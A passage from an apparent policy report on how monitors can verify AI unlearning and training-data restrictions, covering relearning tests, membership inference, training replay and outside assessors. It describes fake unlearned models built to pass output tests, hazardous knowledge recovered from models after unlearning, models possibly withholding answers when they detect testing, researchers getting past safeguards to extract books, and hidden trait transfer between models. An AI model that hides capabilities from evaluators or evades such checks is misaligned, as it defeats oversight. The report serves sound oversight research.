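A model can pass one test and fail another. Xue and colleagues warn that a developer could run several tests and report only the favourable results. An order could prevent this by specifying the tests in advance and requiring the monitor to run them.

Planted markers give a monitor something specific to look for. Suppose a photographer adds a few specially altered pictures to a collection, and a model trained on the collection reacts to them in a distinctive way. Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2025) point out in *SMS* that the loss of this reaction after unlearning shows the collection has been removed only if the developer retrained the model without any of those pictures. Approximate methods erase the altered pictures much faster than the genuine ones, so the reaction can disappear while the genuine photos still influence the model. Wang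 and colleagues therefore hide a marker inside each genuine item, but the developer has to train the model in a special way so that it learns these markers. Neither approach could help with a case like Clarifai's, where nobody is known to have marked the photos.

*Rethinking the Verification of Machine Unlearning* (Zhou, Zhu and Liu, 2026) contains the most direct comparison of output tests with an internal test. The researchers trained image classifiers on three datasets, one of them of faces. Some deletion requests covered a whole category, such as every photo of one person, and others covered 10% of the images, drawn from all categories. For each type of request and each dataset, they used ten original models with ten requests each. They submitted for testing both models that had unlearned the images, by retraining or by one of several other methods, and fakes that only appeared to have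 done so.

Three tests checked the submissions using the models' outputs: accuracy on the deleted images, membership inference, and the change in the models' answers. On average, 97.0% of the fakes passed when the deleted images made up whole categories, and 97.7% passed when the images were scattered. The fakes gave the answers needed to pass but still contained the internal calculations the models had learned from the deleted images. A dishonest developer can therefore pass all three tests, because they all rely on answers the developer controls.

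Zhou and colleagues then ran the original and submitted models side by side and compared their intermediate signals. Any further training shifts these signals somewhat, so they also measured the shift for similar images that the model was allowed to keep. They accepted a submission only if the signals for the deleted images had shifted significantly more on at least two of four measures. For deletions of whole categories, the test rejected 99.5% of the fakes and accepted 98.9% of the genuine submissions. For deletions of scattered images, it rejected 99.8% of the fakes and accepted 94.9% of the genuine submissions.

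The internal test wrongly rejected about 4% of models that the researchers had retrained without the scattered images, so a failed test should lead to further investigation rather than an automatic penalty. The test also accepted many models when the researchers had removed only three-quarters of the requested images. It passed 84.2% of these models for whole categories and 64.7% for scattered images. A developer ordered to remove 10,000 photos could therefore keep 2,500 of them and still have a good chance of passing.

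The test also requires the original model, which is another reason for a neutral party to keep a sealed copy. The monitor would have to confirm that the model tested was the one customers used, because Zhou and colleagues assume this. They studied only image classifiers and left models that generate text or images for future work.

### Hazardous knowledge and relearning tests

A rule about what a model can do requires different evidence from a rule about what data it was trained on. If Everalbum had destroyed its face recognition models and trained a new one on photos it was allowed to use, the company would have complied even though the new model could still recognise faces.

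Much of the research on removing capabilities concerns knowledge that could help someone build a weapon. The standard measure is WMDP (Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy), a set of multiple-choice questions on subjects including biosecurity and cybersecurity. Experts wrote the biology questions to cover knowledge related to biological weapons but not dangerous in itself. Each question has four possible answers, so a model without this knowledge should score about 25%. Because the questions are a proxy, a low score suggests that a model lacks the background for dangerous work but doesn't measure its ability to do that work.

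A low score can also mean that the model still has the knowledge but doesn't use it. In *Does Unlearning Truly Unlearn?* (2024), Doshi and Stickland tested two unlearning methods that had done well on standard benchmarks. Rewording the questions or first showing the model five examples could raise its accuracy more than tenfold.

In *Do Unlearning Methods Remove Information from Language Model Weights?* (2024), Deeb and Roger designed a way to test whether unlearning has removed knowledge from a model or only hidden it. Their premise is that if a fact is gone, the weights should contain no information about it. For example, the World Health Organization was founded in 1948. If a model has completely unlearned that date, its weights should be no different from what they would have been if the true date were 1949.

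Nobody can check this directly, so the researchers used a relearning test:

1. They collected facts that don't help anyone guess one another, such as the years of unrelated events.
2. They used an unlearning method on all of them.
3. They retrained the model on four-fifths of the facts.
4. They tested it on the remaining fifth.

Retraining the model on some of the facts could not have taught it the others, because they don't follow from the ones it was retrained on. If the model now answers questions about them correctly, that knowledge must have been in the weights all along, and the retraining only made it usable again.

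The researchers tried three unlearning methods, mainly on Llama 3, a language model with 8 billion weights. They then retrained each unlearned model and the original in the same way and compared their accuracy. On facts the original had learned during its main training, the unlearned models recovered at least 88% of the original's accuracy, so the methods had mostly hidden the knowledge rather than removed it.

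One of those methods, RMU, disturbs the model's internal signals when it processes hazardous questions. A test that measured only changes in those signals would probably have found a large one, and the model would have passed. The internal test that caught the fake image classifiers might therefore fail on language models, because their internal signals can change while the knowledge remains recoverable.

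Deeb and Roger also taught a model the birthdays of invented people and then had it unlearn them. Their results suggest that knowledge added this late is easier to remove than knowledge from the main training. A developer who demonstrated an unlearning method on newly taught facts could therefore make it look more effective than it would be on the data an order covers.

### Why a failed attempt to elicit knowledge proves little

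If a monitor gets a model to explain something it was supposed to have lost, the model hasn't lost it. Failing to get an answer is much weaker evidence that it has. A monitor can draw conclusions about a whole training table from a random sample of its rows, but can't randomly sample the ways to question a model because nobody has a complete list of them. After 300 failures, the monitor may have learned only that those 300 approaches don't work. A model may also withhold answers because it detects that it is being tested.

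More determined testers have repeatedly recovered knowledge that standard tests missed. *REBEL* (2026) found that a more persistent automated search could still extract answers from models that scored close to chance on WMDP's biology questions after unlearning. *LLM Unlearning for Cyber Defense* (2026), a survey, describes a case in which researchers with access to a model's internals restored its biology score to 64.7% without changing any weights. The score had been 64.4% before unlearning.

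The monitor's access therefore affects how much can be concluded from a model's failure on a test. If the monitor could only type questions, as any customer can, a failure shows that ordinary use is unlikely to reveal the knowledge. That may be enough for a rule about a product whose weights remain on the developer's computers, but not if the developer publishes the weights, because anyone can then examine and retrain the model.

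### Never training on the data

A developer can avoid the problem of removal by filtering the data before training. *Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper and colleagues, 2025) tested this by training several language models from scratch, each with 6.9 billion weights. The researchers searched all the training documents for terms associated with hazardous biology. In one version, they discarded every document with enough of these terms to look suspicious, which removed 8.42% of the documents in the main stage of training and 9.36% in a shorter final stage. In another, a small AI classifier reviewed the suspicious documents from the final stage and allowed some of them back in. The filtering used less than 1% of the computing needed for training.

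The filtered models did poorly on questions about hazardous biology and showed no loss of unrelated abilities. The researchers then retrained them for up to 10,000 steps on as many as 300 million tokens, or word fragments, of text about biological threats. The filtered models resisted relearning more than ten times longer than models with the best existing protections applied after training. Earlier protections had usually failed within a few hundred steps.

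This experiment also helps explain why a capability can survive the deletion of its source data. O'Brien and colleagues excluded about one document in twelve to keep the models from learning a single subject, though they deliberately removed more than they needed to. A deletion order usually covers particular files. If a court made a developer delete one stolen virology textbook and retrain from scratch, the new model could learn much of the same material from journal articles, lecture notes and other textbooks. It might be just as capable as the old model even though the developer had fully obeyed the order.

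A filtered model could still use hazardous information when the researchers put it in the prompt, as a search tool would. Adding a second protection after training helped, but no combination they tested withstood an attack that both retrained the model and supplied the information. A court that wants to restrict what a whole product can do would therefore have to consider its search tools as well as its weights.

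Filtering also requires the developer to know what to exclude before training, but deletion orders usually come afterwards. Filtering an existing model's data means retraining from scratch, which is the expense unlearning is supposed to avoid. The models in this study were small, and the researchers did not try to make them competitive with the best models of their size. A much more capable model might work out some of the missing knowledge from the biology left in its training data.

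Filtering, though, gives a monitor better evidence than unlearning does. The monitor can read the list of terms, rerun the filter on a sample of documents and look for hazardous documents it missed. If an engineer claims to have changed the weights after training, the monitor has nothing comparable to inspect.

### Unlearning methods in 2026

Unlearning has improved considerably since Deeb and Roger published their results. *Robust LLM Unlearning Against Relearning Attacks* (2026) used their test on stricter versions of the WMDP questions, from which researchers had removed overlapping items. The best new method almost eliminated recovery in biology, while an earlier method allowed most of the lost knowledge of cybersecurity to return:

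| Method and subject | Original score | After unlearning | After relearning |
|---|---|---|---|
| New method, biology | 64.0% | 22.8% | 26.4% |
| Earlier method, cybersecurity | 57.6% | 28.0% | 50.5% |

The new method's score after relearning is close to the 25% expected from guessing. The model's score on a test of general knowledge barely fell, from 65.1% to 64.5%. This is the strongest evidence so far that a developer can remove knowledge from a language model instead of hiding it. It doesn't show that unlearning works as well as filtering, because the relearning test used a limited set of facts, while O'Brien and colleagues retrained their models on hundreds of millions of tokens.

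Other recent methods are less complete. *Model Immunization Beyond Condition Numbers* (2026) reports that a model's biology score rose from 26% after a standard unlearning method to 63% after relearning from 60 samples. With an added protection, the model reached only 36%. *Not All Change Is Damage* (2026) describes another protection that reduced recovery on WMDP. It also worked when retraining could change every weight, but that test used facts about fictional authors. Models learn those facts in a short extra round of training, and Deeb and Roger suspected that knowledge learned this way was easier to remove.

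A monitor who retrains a model on too few examples can wrongly report that unlearning succeeded. *Unlearning Deceptive Behaviors in LLMs with Contrastive Forget Sets* (2026) tested models that had unlearned a deceptive behaviour. One of them showed the behaviour in only 2% to 3% of cases after retraining on ten examples, but in 88% of cases after retraining on twenty-five.

A model can also fail to relearn removed material because the unlearning damaged it so badly that it can't learn anything. *LLM Unlearning Evaluation with TRIAGE* (2026) includes three versions of Llama 3.1 damaged in this way, and their scores on the removed material rose by no more than 1.2 percentage points. A score can also rise without the targeted knowledge coming back, as happened in another damaged model when retraining partly repaired its general abilities. To tell these cases apart, a monitor needs to test unrelated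 abilities before and after relearning.

### Setting a threshold

No test can prove that knowledge is entirely absent, so a developer could reasonably complain that it can never satisfy a rule against a capability. The best answer is to measure how much work it takes to restore the capability and have the order set the minimum amount required. Regulators accept limits of this kind elsewhere. For example, a laboratory can certify that a safe resists certain tools for a certain time without proving that it is impossible to open.

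The threshold needs a point of comparison. Deeb and Roger criticised earlier relearning tests because they had none. If a model relearns a subject in 500 steps, that might mean the knowledge was hidden, or just that the subject is easy to learn. A reference model that never had the knowledge can settle this. Suppose a monitor gives three models the same retraining and gets these scores on questions that the retraining didn't cover:

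| Model | Before retraining | After 100 steps | After 1,000 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reference, never trained on the subject | 25% | 26% | 33% |
| Unlearned model A | 25% | 27% | 35% |
| Unlearned model B | 25% | 52% | 61% |

All three would pass a simple question test. An order could require that after 1,000 training steps the unlearned model score no more than five percentage points above the reference. Model A would meet this limit, but model B would fail because most of its knowledge was only hidden. The order would also need to fix the training data and settings, let the monitor try several learning rates, and require the model to keep its unrelated abilities.

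The reference model is hard to get. A model of the same size, trained without the hazardous material, would already satisfy the order, and the developer could release it instead. A monitor would therefore usually have to rely on pairs of smaller models, one trained on filtered data and one on unfiltered data, like those O'Brien and colleagues have published. These would show roughly how fast a model learns the subject if it wasn't trained on it before, but a larger model might learn it faster for reasons unrelated to hidden knowledge.

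Developers may also learn to pass the test. Some methods are designed to make a model slower to retrain, and Deeb and Roger warn that this can make hidden knowledge appear to be gone. For a published model, slower retraining has some value in itself because it makes misuse more expensive, though the added expense may still be small. The filtered models withstood 300 million tokens of retraining, only about 0.05% of the 550 billion used to train them, so a well-funded group could easily afford to go further.

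A threshold works for a rule that limits a capability, because the public's risk depends on how easily someone can restore that capability. It would be a poor substitute for an order like Everalbum's, because the developer may have used the data even if the model takes a lot of training to relearn it.

Whatever the threshold, a result applies only to the version the monitor tested. Doshi and Stickland found that training an unlearned model on unrelated data could restore almost all of its earlier performance. A developer could therefore bring the knowledge back by accident during a routine update, without using the prohibited material again. The monitor would have to repeat the relearning test on every new version before release.

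## Tracing what a model was trained on

To find out whether a developer used certain data, a monitor can look for evidence in the finished model or in the training record. Copyright owners and other outsiders usually have only the model, and much of the research assumes the same limit.

### Membership inference

Membership inference is a statistical test of whether a given item was in a model's training data. *Membership Inference Attacks Against Machine Learning Models* (Shokri, Stronati and colleagues, 2016) showed that it could succeed against classifiers built with commercial services such as Google's and Amazon's.

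The test relies on training lowering a model's error on the examples it is trained on. For a language model, the simplest statistic is the loss, which is the average of −log p over the tokens in a document, where p is the probability the model assigns to each token given the text before it. The loss is low when the model predicts the text well. The test flags a document as probable training data if its loss is below a threshold.

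A low loss may only mean that the text is easy. Any good model can predict a standard copyright notice, whether or not it trained on that copy. Stronger tests allow for this by using a reference model, which is a similar model that never trained on the document:

score = average of (log p from the tested model − log p from the reference model)

A test's accuracy is described by two rates. The true positive rate is the share of documents the developer trained on that the test flags, and the false positive rate is the share of other documents that it flags. Suppose a monitor tests 10,000 documents with a true positive rate of 5% and a false positive rate of 1%. If the developer trained on none of them, the test will flag about 100. If the developer trained on 200, the test will flag about 108, made up of 10 of those 200 and 98 of the other 9,800. Chance moves the total by about 10 either way,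 so the monitor couldn't tell the two cases apart. The monitor also couldn't tell which documents the developer had trained on, since about 98 of the 108 would be false alarms.

The same test would work well if the developer had used all 10,000 documents, because it would flag about 500 of them. But the monitor has to know the false positive rate accurately. At a true rate of 1.1%, the test would flag about 110 documents even if the developer had used none.

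### Finding documents that the developer did not use

To measure the false positive rate, a monitor needs documents that resemble the suspect ones and that the developer certainly didn't use. Zhang, Das and colleagues (2024), in *Membership Inference Attacks Cannot Prove that a Model Was Trained*, argue that outsiders can't get them. For a particular document x, the two rates are

false positive rate = Pr(test flags x, if the developer trained without x)

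true positive rate = Pr(test flags x, if the developer trained with x)

Measuring the first rate directly means training the model many times without x. An outsider doesn't know the rest of the training data and couldn't afford the computing, so people test other documents instead.

A newspaper might compare its older articles with those published after the developer finished collecting data. The newer articles mention people and events that don't appear in the training data, so the model would have a higher loss on them even if the developer had used none of the older ones. Unpublished drafts are a closer match, but publishing a work leads other people to write about it online. Zhang and colleagues imagine that J.K. Rowling picked the name Harry Potter at random and could equally well have chosen Leo Osborne. A model that wasn't trained on the novels would still have a lower loss on the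 published version than on a Leo Osborne draft, because its training data would include reviews, fan sites and encyclopedia articles about Harry Potter.

Rezaei and Liu (2022), in *On the Discredibility of Membership Inference Attacks*, found that membership inference tests often flag items that were not used in training but closely resemble items that were. A company accused on the basis of such a test could demonstrate this in court to discredit the auditor's evidence.

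Random numbers avoid the difficulty. Suppose a publisher picks a nine-digit number at random and hides it in the code of a web page. If a model was never trained on the page, the real number is no more predictable to it than any other of the billion possibilities. The chance that the real number ranks among the k most predictable out of N is at most k/N, so counting a rank in the top 10 million as evidence of training would give a false positive rate of at most 1%. Like other planted markers, though, the number is no use in a dispute over pages that nobody marked.

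Some datasets already contain suitable random text. *Natural Identifiers for Privacy and Data Audits in Large Language Models* (Rossi, Marek and colleagues, 2026) uses strings such as file hashes, shortened web addresses and cryptocurrency wallet addresses. An auditor can generate any number of new strings of the same kind and check whether the model predicts the dataset's strings better than the new ones. In tests on open models with known training data, the method identified which datasets the developers had used, with no false positives. It suits code and technical forums, where these strings are common, but would not help with a novel or a collection of photographs. Like Harry Potter's name, a string that people had copied to other websites could also mislead the auditor, because the model might have learned it there.

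### How well the strongest tests work

Researchers who train the models themselves can avoid having to find comparable documents. Hayes, Shumailov and colleagues (2025), in *Strong Membership Inference Attacks on Massive Datasets and (Moderately) Large Language Models*, trained more than 4,000 models with between 10 million and 1 billion weights. They trained each reference model on a random half of the candidate documents. They then compared the tested model with 128 of these references, which showed how models usually respond to a document with and without training on it.

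The measure of success was the chance that a document used in training would score higher than an unused one, which is 50% for guessing. When each document appeared only once in training, as is common in large training runs, the result stayed below 70%, and it was 55% for the largest model. Among the 1,000 documents that the test most strongly identified as training data for one model, 713 were. Guessing would have found about 500, so the test was clearly better than chance, but it would also have supported 287 false accusations.

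Repetition made the documents easier to detect. For a model with 44 million weights, the result rose from 62% to 74% when the researchers halved the dataset and trained on it twice.

*From Training Exposure to Membership Evidence* (Banaei, Shahzad and colleagues, 2026) used fewer models but a more realistic training run. The Allen Institute for AI has published the training data, data order and intermediate weights of its OLMo 2 language models. The researchers repeated the last 50 billion tokens of the main training of a version with 1 billion weights, but replaced a small part of the data with new documents. They had sorted candidate documents into 7,814 pairs of similar length, source and difficulty, and picked one from each pair at random to insert. The institute's model served as an almost perfect reference because it had trained on the same data in the same order, except for the replacements.

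A single pass of training on a document raised the probability of its tokens by about 2% on average. But the change varied so much between documents that a test based on it detected only 3.8% of the documents used in training, at a false positive rate of 1%. A better statistic detected 8.8%, and setting a separate threshold for each kind of document raised this to 31.4%. Short posts from technical forums were much easier to detect than scientific papers. Without a reference model, none of the tests detected more than 1.6%.

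Collections are easier to test because the variation averages out. Within a pair, the used document's score exceeded the other's by 0.022 on average, with a standard deviation of 0.031. Averaging over 13 pairs divides the standard deviation by √13, giving about 0.009, and an effect of 0.022 is then fairly easy to see. With 13 pairs, the researchers had an 80% chance of detecting that the model had trained on a collection, while accepting a 5% chance of a false alarm. The number depends heavily on the reference model:

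| Reference model | Chance that a used document scores higher | Pairs needed |
|---|---|---|
| Published weights from before the final stage | 60.3% | 87 |
| Retrained on the same data in another order | 74.5% | 14 |
| Identical apart from the inserted documents | 76.7% | 13 |

These numbers apply only when the unused documents closely match the documents being tested. When the researchers compared 13 unused scientific papers with unused forum posts, the test wrongly concluded in more than 99.9% of trials that the model had trained on the papers. The model had trained on many other papers from the same source, which made all such papers more predictable to it. Testing more documents wouldn't correct this error.

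A monitor is better placed than an outsider to run this test, because the developer could supply intermediate weights or train a reference model. Finding documents that the model was not trained on remains a problem. If the developer supplies them and has secretly trained on them too, the model will respond to them much as it does to the suspect documents, and the test will not detect the training. It would be safer to get them from the owner of the suspect data, who may have similar material that has never left its own computers.

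Membership tests could therefore help establish that a developer used a large collection, such as a pirated library, but they are poor evidence about a single book. Ertan, Böge and colleagues conclude in *On the Evidentiary Limits of Membership Inference for Copyright Auditing* (2026) that such tests are insufficient on their own in copyright disputes. They note that the fair-use ruling in the Anthropic case relied on documents and the company's admissions.

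### Getting the model to repeat the text

When a model reproduces several pages of a novel word for word, investigators don't need to calculate a false positive rate. Zhang and colleagues accept such extraction as sound evidence that the model was trained on the text, provided that the passage is long and hard to predict and the prompt doesn't reveal it.

Ahmed, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *Extracting books from production language models*, gave four commercial models the opening words of books and asked them to continue. The models dated from 2025, and two of them cooperated only after the researchers had got around their safeguards. In the best run for each model, the researchers recovered these shares of *Harry Potter and the Sorcerer's Stone* almost word for word:

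| Model | Share of the book |
|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 95.8% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 76.8% |
| Grok 3 | 70.3% |
| GPT-4.1 | 4.0% |

The researchers tried eleven books still in copyright, and most attempts recovered no more than 10% of the text. A failed attempt is weak evidence about whether the developer used a book, since models memorise only a small part of their training data. GPT-4.1's result was low partly because it refused to continue after the first chapter. A monitor with the weights could test the model without the product's filters. Hayes and colleagues found no link between whether membership tests detected a document and whether it could be extracted. They estimated that even the most easily extracted of the 713 documents would take about 230,000 attempts to reproduce with 90% confidence.

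Short passages can also wrongly suggest that a model was trained on a text. In *Language Models May Verbatim Complete Text They Were Not Explicitly Trained On*, Liu, Choquette-Choo and colleagues (2025) collected 50-token sequences that a model could complete exactly from the first half. They deleted every exact copy of those sequences from the training data and trained a new model from scratch, which could still complete about 40% of them. Some had near-duplicates in the data, and others followed a predictable pattern such as counting. When they also removed partial matches, the share fell to about 1%.

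A long extract proves that the text reached the model, but it doesn't show which copy the developer used. A pirated novel and a scan of a purchased one contain the same words, but in Anthropic's case, whether the company had to pay depended on which kind of copy it had. A monitor could tell the two apart only from records of where the developer got its files.

### Re-running parts of the training

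RealPage's models should be small enough for a monitor to retrain completely, but repeating the whole training run of a large language model would cost about as much as the original. Choi, Shavit and Duvenaud (2023), in *Tools for Verifying Neural Models' Training Data*, propose a cheaper procedure in which the monitor repeats only selected parts:

1. Before training, the developer fixes the dataset and calculates a hash of every item. It combines these hashes with a random number to produce a seed, which determines both the starting weights and the order of the data.
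2. During training, the developer saves the weights at regular intervals. The data used between two saves form a segment.
3. The developer gives the monitor the data, code, settings and saved weights.
4. The monitor recalculates the seed and confirms that it produces the reported starting weights and data order.
5. The monitor runs inexpensive checks on every segment to find suspicious ones.
6. The monitor re-runs the suspicious segments and a random selection of others, then compares the resulting weights with the saved ones.

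The first step prevents the developer from inventing a training history that leads to the finished model. Without it, a developer could choose starting weights close to the final ones, or arrange harmless data so that each update moved the weights toward them. Changing even one character in the dataset produces a different seed and a completely different order of the data, so the developer can't later replace a prohibited document with a permitted one and keep the rest of the record.

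For the checks that need little compute, the monitor uses the same effect as membership inference. A model predicts data it has just trained on better than similar data that the developer held back. If the saved weights for segment 7 don't predict segment 7's data better than the held-back data, the developer probably didn't train on it. The monitor also measures how far the weights moved in each segment, because an unusually large jump suggests extra training. If the monitor sampled 1% of the data, these checks would add about 1.3% to the compute used in the original run.

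In the last step, the monitor divides the distance between its recomputed weights and the developer's saved weights by the distance the weights moved during the segment. Suppose the weights moved 10 units and the two versions end up 0.2 units apart, a difference of 2%. If honest repetitions on different machines vary by up to 3%, the segment passes.

Choi and colleagues tested their methods mainly on a version of GPT-2 with 124 million weights, which they trained on 8.8 billion tokens. The checks exposed a record that joined two separate training runs and another that contained made-up intermediate weights. They also detected when a developer had skipped some of the data it claimed to have used. Re-running a segment of training revealed undisclosed data, even when the researchers had added only 5% of a different kind of data, computer code.

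To find prohibited data, the monitor still has to re-run a segment that contains it. Suppose a training run has 1,000 segments and the monitor repeats 50 at random. If the developer added prohibited data to 100 segments, the monitor has a better than 99% chance of picking at least one. If only one segment contains the data, the chance is 5%. An unusual jump in the weights might point the monitor to that segment, but a small addition may not cause one, and its effect could also be smaller than the differences between machines' results. Choi and colleagues say their method cannot yet detect copyright violations for this reason. A monitor could use it to check for a whole pirated library but not for a single novel.

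The procedure also doesn't suit reinforcement learning, because the model produces data during training and the developer can't fix that data in advance. This is a serious gap in 2026, when companies rely heavily on reinforcement learning to train their best models.

Developers will hesitate to hand over such valuable records. *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?* (2023) suggests running the checks on a secure cluster that has no outside connection and keeps no data afterwards. The monitor would hold only hashes of the files, to confirm that the developer had loaded the right ones. This protects trade secrets, but someone still has to examine the dataset to decide whether it contains anything the order prohibits.

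### Exact repetition on different hardware

The monitor needs a tolerance because computers round numbers, so the order in which they add them can change the result. Suppose a machine keeps three digits and adds 100, 0.4 and 0.4. Adding 0.4 to 100 gives 100.4, which rounds to 100, and adding the second 0.4 gives 100 again. Adding the two 0.4s first gives 0.8, and 100.8 rounds to 101. AI chips split long sums among thousands of parallel calculations, and different chips combine the parts in different orders. Over many steps, these small differences produce different weights.

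One solution is to make every machine calculate in the same order. *Verde* (2025) introduced a software library that does this, and researchers at the company Gensyn have since used it to train a language model with 1.6 billion weights. *OPEN-1B* (Donaghy, Wilcox and colleagues, 2026) published the model's training data and code, along with its weights after every 100 training steps. Anyone can repeat a step on an NVIDIA chip, an Apple computer or an ordinary processor and should get the published result, down to the last digit. The fixed order makes some calculations slower.

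When a training step can be repeated exactly, the monitor doesn't have to allow for small differences in the results, so even one extra document would show up, but only if the monitor repeats the step that contains it. Donaghy and colleagues want many volunteers to check different steps until they have covered the whole run, which is possible because Gensyn has published everything. A monitor checking a commercial developer in confidence would have to pay for all that computing or go back to sampling.

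A developer also has to adopt Gensyn's method before training begins. *Hawkeye* (2026) describes how to check work done with ordinary software, by reproducing an NVIDIA chip's matrix multiplications exactly on a standard processor. The results matched the chips' in every test on 4,096 by 4,096 matrices, and the checker only has to know which chip the developer used. Matrix multiplication makes up most of the computation in training, but a monitor would also have to reproduce the other operations to repeat a full training step.

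### Cryptographic proofs

A zero-knowledge proof could in principle let a developer prove to the monitor that it carried out a calculation correctly without revealing confidential data or weights. But the survey *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (2026) explains that training is much harder to prove than ordinary use of a model, because it takes far more computation, runs for a long time and often involves randomness.

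Proofs of complete training remain far too slow for large models. *zkLLMPoT* (Liang, Guo and colleagues, 2026) cites an earlier system that needed about 15 minutes to prove each training step of VGG-11, a small image classifier. Choi and colleagues trained their GPT-2 model for 18,000 steps. Proving that many steps at 15 minutes each would take more than six months, and each step of a language model would take longer to prove.

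Proofs are more practical when a developer trains only a small number of weights. *Verifiable Fine-Tuning for LLMs* (2025) presents a system for LoRA (low-rank adaptation), a common technique that leaves the original weights unchanged and trains a small set of additional ones. Each step took about 17 or 31 seconds to prove, depending on how many weights the researchers added. A run of 10,000 steps would take roughly two to four days to prove, but a laptop could verify the final proof in about a fifth of a second.

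Liang and colleagues handle larger models by proving how a model scored on a test instead of how the developer trained it. The developer commits to the model's weights, the auditor chooses the test questions, and the developer proves the model's score. Proving the main operations took 41 to 59 seconds for models with 1.1 to 1.5 billion weights and 131 seconds for one with 13 billion. The proof could help enforce a limit on what a model does, since the developer couldn't swap in a safer model for the test, but it couldn't show that a prohibited dataset played no part in training.

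### Runs that the developer never discloses

Every method of checking a training record starts from a run the developer has declared. A developer could hand over an accurate record of one model and train another on prohibited data without declaring it. The monitor could ask for the missing record if the developer released the second model, but might never learn the model existed if the developer kept it for internal use.

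The monitor could compare the developer's computing capacity with the jobs it declares. Suppose a company has 10,000 AI chips, which provide 7.2 million chip-hours in a 30-day month, and its declared jobs used 6.9 million. The remaining 300,000 chip-hours could be idle time or an undisclosed run. This comparison would make it hard to hide the training of a very large model, but a developer could fine-tune an existing model on a few thousand prohibited documents with a tiny fraction of those hours. It could also rent chips from someone else.

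*Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) describes proposals for more reliable records of training. In one, inspectors would read logs from a sample of chips and match them to declared training runs. In another, a tamper-proof processor attached to each chip would record how much the chip computed and on which data, so a developer could prove it had not carried out certain operations. Until chips have such equipment, a monitor will have to rely on cloud bills, storage logs and employees willing to talk.

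An undisclosed model could also influence a declared one through the text it writes. Cloud and colleagues demonstrated a surprising form of this in *Subliminal Learning* (2025), in an experiment described in *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (2026). The researchers told a "teacher" model that it was obsessed with cats, then had it continue sequences of numbers such as 845, 778, 982. They trained a "student" model on those numbers, and it sometimes became obsessed with cats too, answering a question about its favourite animal with "Purrfect! Cats, of course!"

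Cloud and colleagues got this result reliably with OpenAI's GPT-4o and GPT-4.1, and also showed it with Qwen2.5, an open model with 7 billion weights. The effect disappeared when the teacher and student started from different base models. The later paper attributes the effect to LoRA. Its researchers could examine this only in open models, because OpenAI doesn't disclose how its customer training service adjusts the weights.

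If that explanation is right, the effect may not occur when a developer trains all of a model's weights. The models in the experiments also passed on preferences, which is very different from passing on the text of a book. The experiments still show that a monitor can't judge data written by a model just by reading it, since a search of the number sequences for any mention of cats would find nothing. The monitor would need to know which model wrote the data and what that model had trained on, and an order could also require the developer to keep records of both.

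### Inspections and public summaries

In their copyright lawsuit against OpenAI, The New York Times, the Daily News and other newspapers have been able to search the company's training data directly. In 2024 OpenAI provided two virtual machines on which the newspapers' lawyers and experts could look for their articles. That November, the lawyers told the court that they had spent more than 150 hours searching when OpenAI engineers erased their programs and results from one of the machines. OpenAI recovered much of the material, but without its folder structure and file names, so the lawyers could no longer use it to show where the newspapers' articles had been used to build the models.

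The lawyers said they had no reason to think the deletion was intentional. OpenAI denied that any files were lost and blamed a configuration change that the newspapers had requested. Whoever was at fault, the newspapers depended on the company they were suing to preserve their evidence. A monitor should store search results on equipment that the developer can't alter, and keep hashes of the files searched so that it can later prove what those files contained.

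The European Union requires developers of general-purpose models to publish a summary of their training data, which most people will never get to inspect directly. The European Commission's template covers categories such as public datasets, licensed data and material collected from websites. Most developers have to name only the 10% of website domains from which they collected the most content. An author could therefore learn that a developer had used a large online library, but usually not whether it had used a particular book or a small personal website.

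*Quality Assessment of Public Summary of Training Content for GPAI models* (2026) proposes a checklist for grading these summaries. The checklist also covers the template's question about how the developer respected copyright owners' opt-outs. Any reader can answer the checklist's questions about clarity, but an outsider generally can't answer those about accuracy. *The Limits of AI Data Transparency Policy* (2026) points out that even regulators would find it hard to verify that a developer had licensed all its data. If a developer offered a service that told people whether their work was in the training set, someone would need access to the data to check the answers.

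The requirement took effect in August 2025, and the Commission gained the power to enforce it a year later. *SuperLocalMemory 4.0* (2026), a paper on software for AI agents, reports that the Commission can now request information from developers, obtain access to their models and order a recall. These powers may make the summaries more useful, because the Commission can compare a developer's summary with the developer's internal records. That comparison could expose a source missing from the summary if the developer kept a record of using it.

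## Outside assessors at Anthropic and OpenAI, and what they could verify

In autumn 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI began letting outside assessors work in their offices and see some of the records that a monitor of a training restriction would need. Both companies did so voluntarily, and neither aimed to enforce a training restriction. The assessors mostly study whether the most capable models might act against their developers' wishes, and whether safeguards would catch them if they did. Still, the terms show how much two leading developers will let outsiders see without a court order.

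### The terms at each company

In September, Anthropic pledged to give assessors the kind of access an employee has. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, then promised the same (Mowshowitz, *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, 2026). Anthropic started with METR, a non-profit that tests frontier models (Anthropic, *An update on independent evaluators*, 15 October 2026). OpenAI followed a month later with four assessors, named in its *Our first phase of embedded assessments*: METR; Apollo Research, which studies whether models scheme against their developers; Transluce, a non-profit research lab; and Goodfire, which analyses models' internal signals.

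| | METR at Anthropic | The four assessors at OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| Who chose them | Anthropic | OpenAI, which also approves Transluce's individual staff |
| Who pays | Anthropic and METR are discussing trials that METR would fund itself | Transluce takes no payment, but OpenAI covers its computing costs |
| What they may see | Roughly what Anthropic's own risk team sees, except customer data, privileged material and, normally, model architecture | Selected models, saved weights, code, data and monitoring records, depending on the project |
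| Redaction and delay | Anthropic can't veto a report but can remove information in set categories | OpenAI can request redactions, and time to fix problems before publication |
| Term | "Ongoing", in the words of Anthropic's pledge | Six weeks for Transluce, four months for Apollo |

This account of Anthropic's terms relies largely on a Japanese news article, *アンソロピック、第三者評価機関METRの6人に社員並みの社内権限 リスク分析の公表に拒否権持たず* (春夏冬, 2026). Six METR employees have company computers and desks at Anthropic, which encourages its staff to talk to them as they would to a colleague working on the same risks. The contract separates this team from the rest of METR. Anthropic normally withholds the architecture (the design of the network that the weights belong to) because METR also works with other companies and might leak it by accident. Staff can share it with explicit approval if it matters to a risk.

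Anthropic decides what falls into the categories it may redact. As a safeguard, METR may tell the public what access it had and whether it thinks a redaction was justified. Anthropic's other assessors have less protection. SecureBio, a biosecurity research group, reviewed part of an earlier risk report from documents. Over two months, it received the unredacted report, 110 pages of extra material and answers to more than 70 questions. Anthropic could have vetoed the result.

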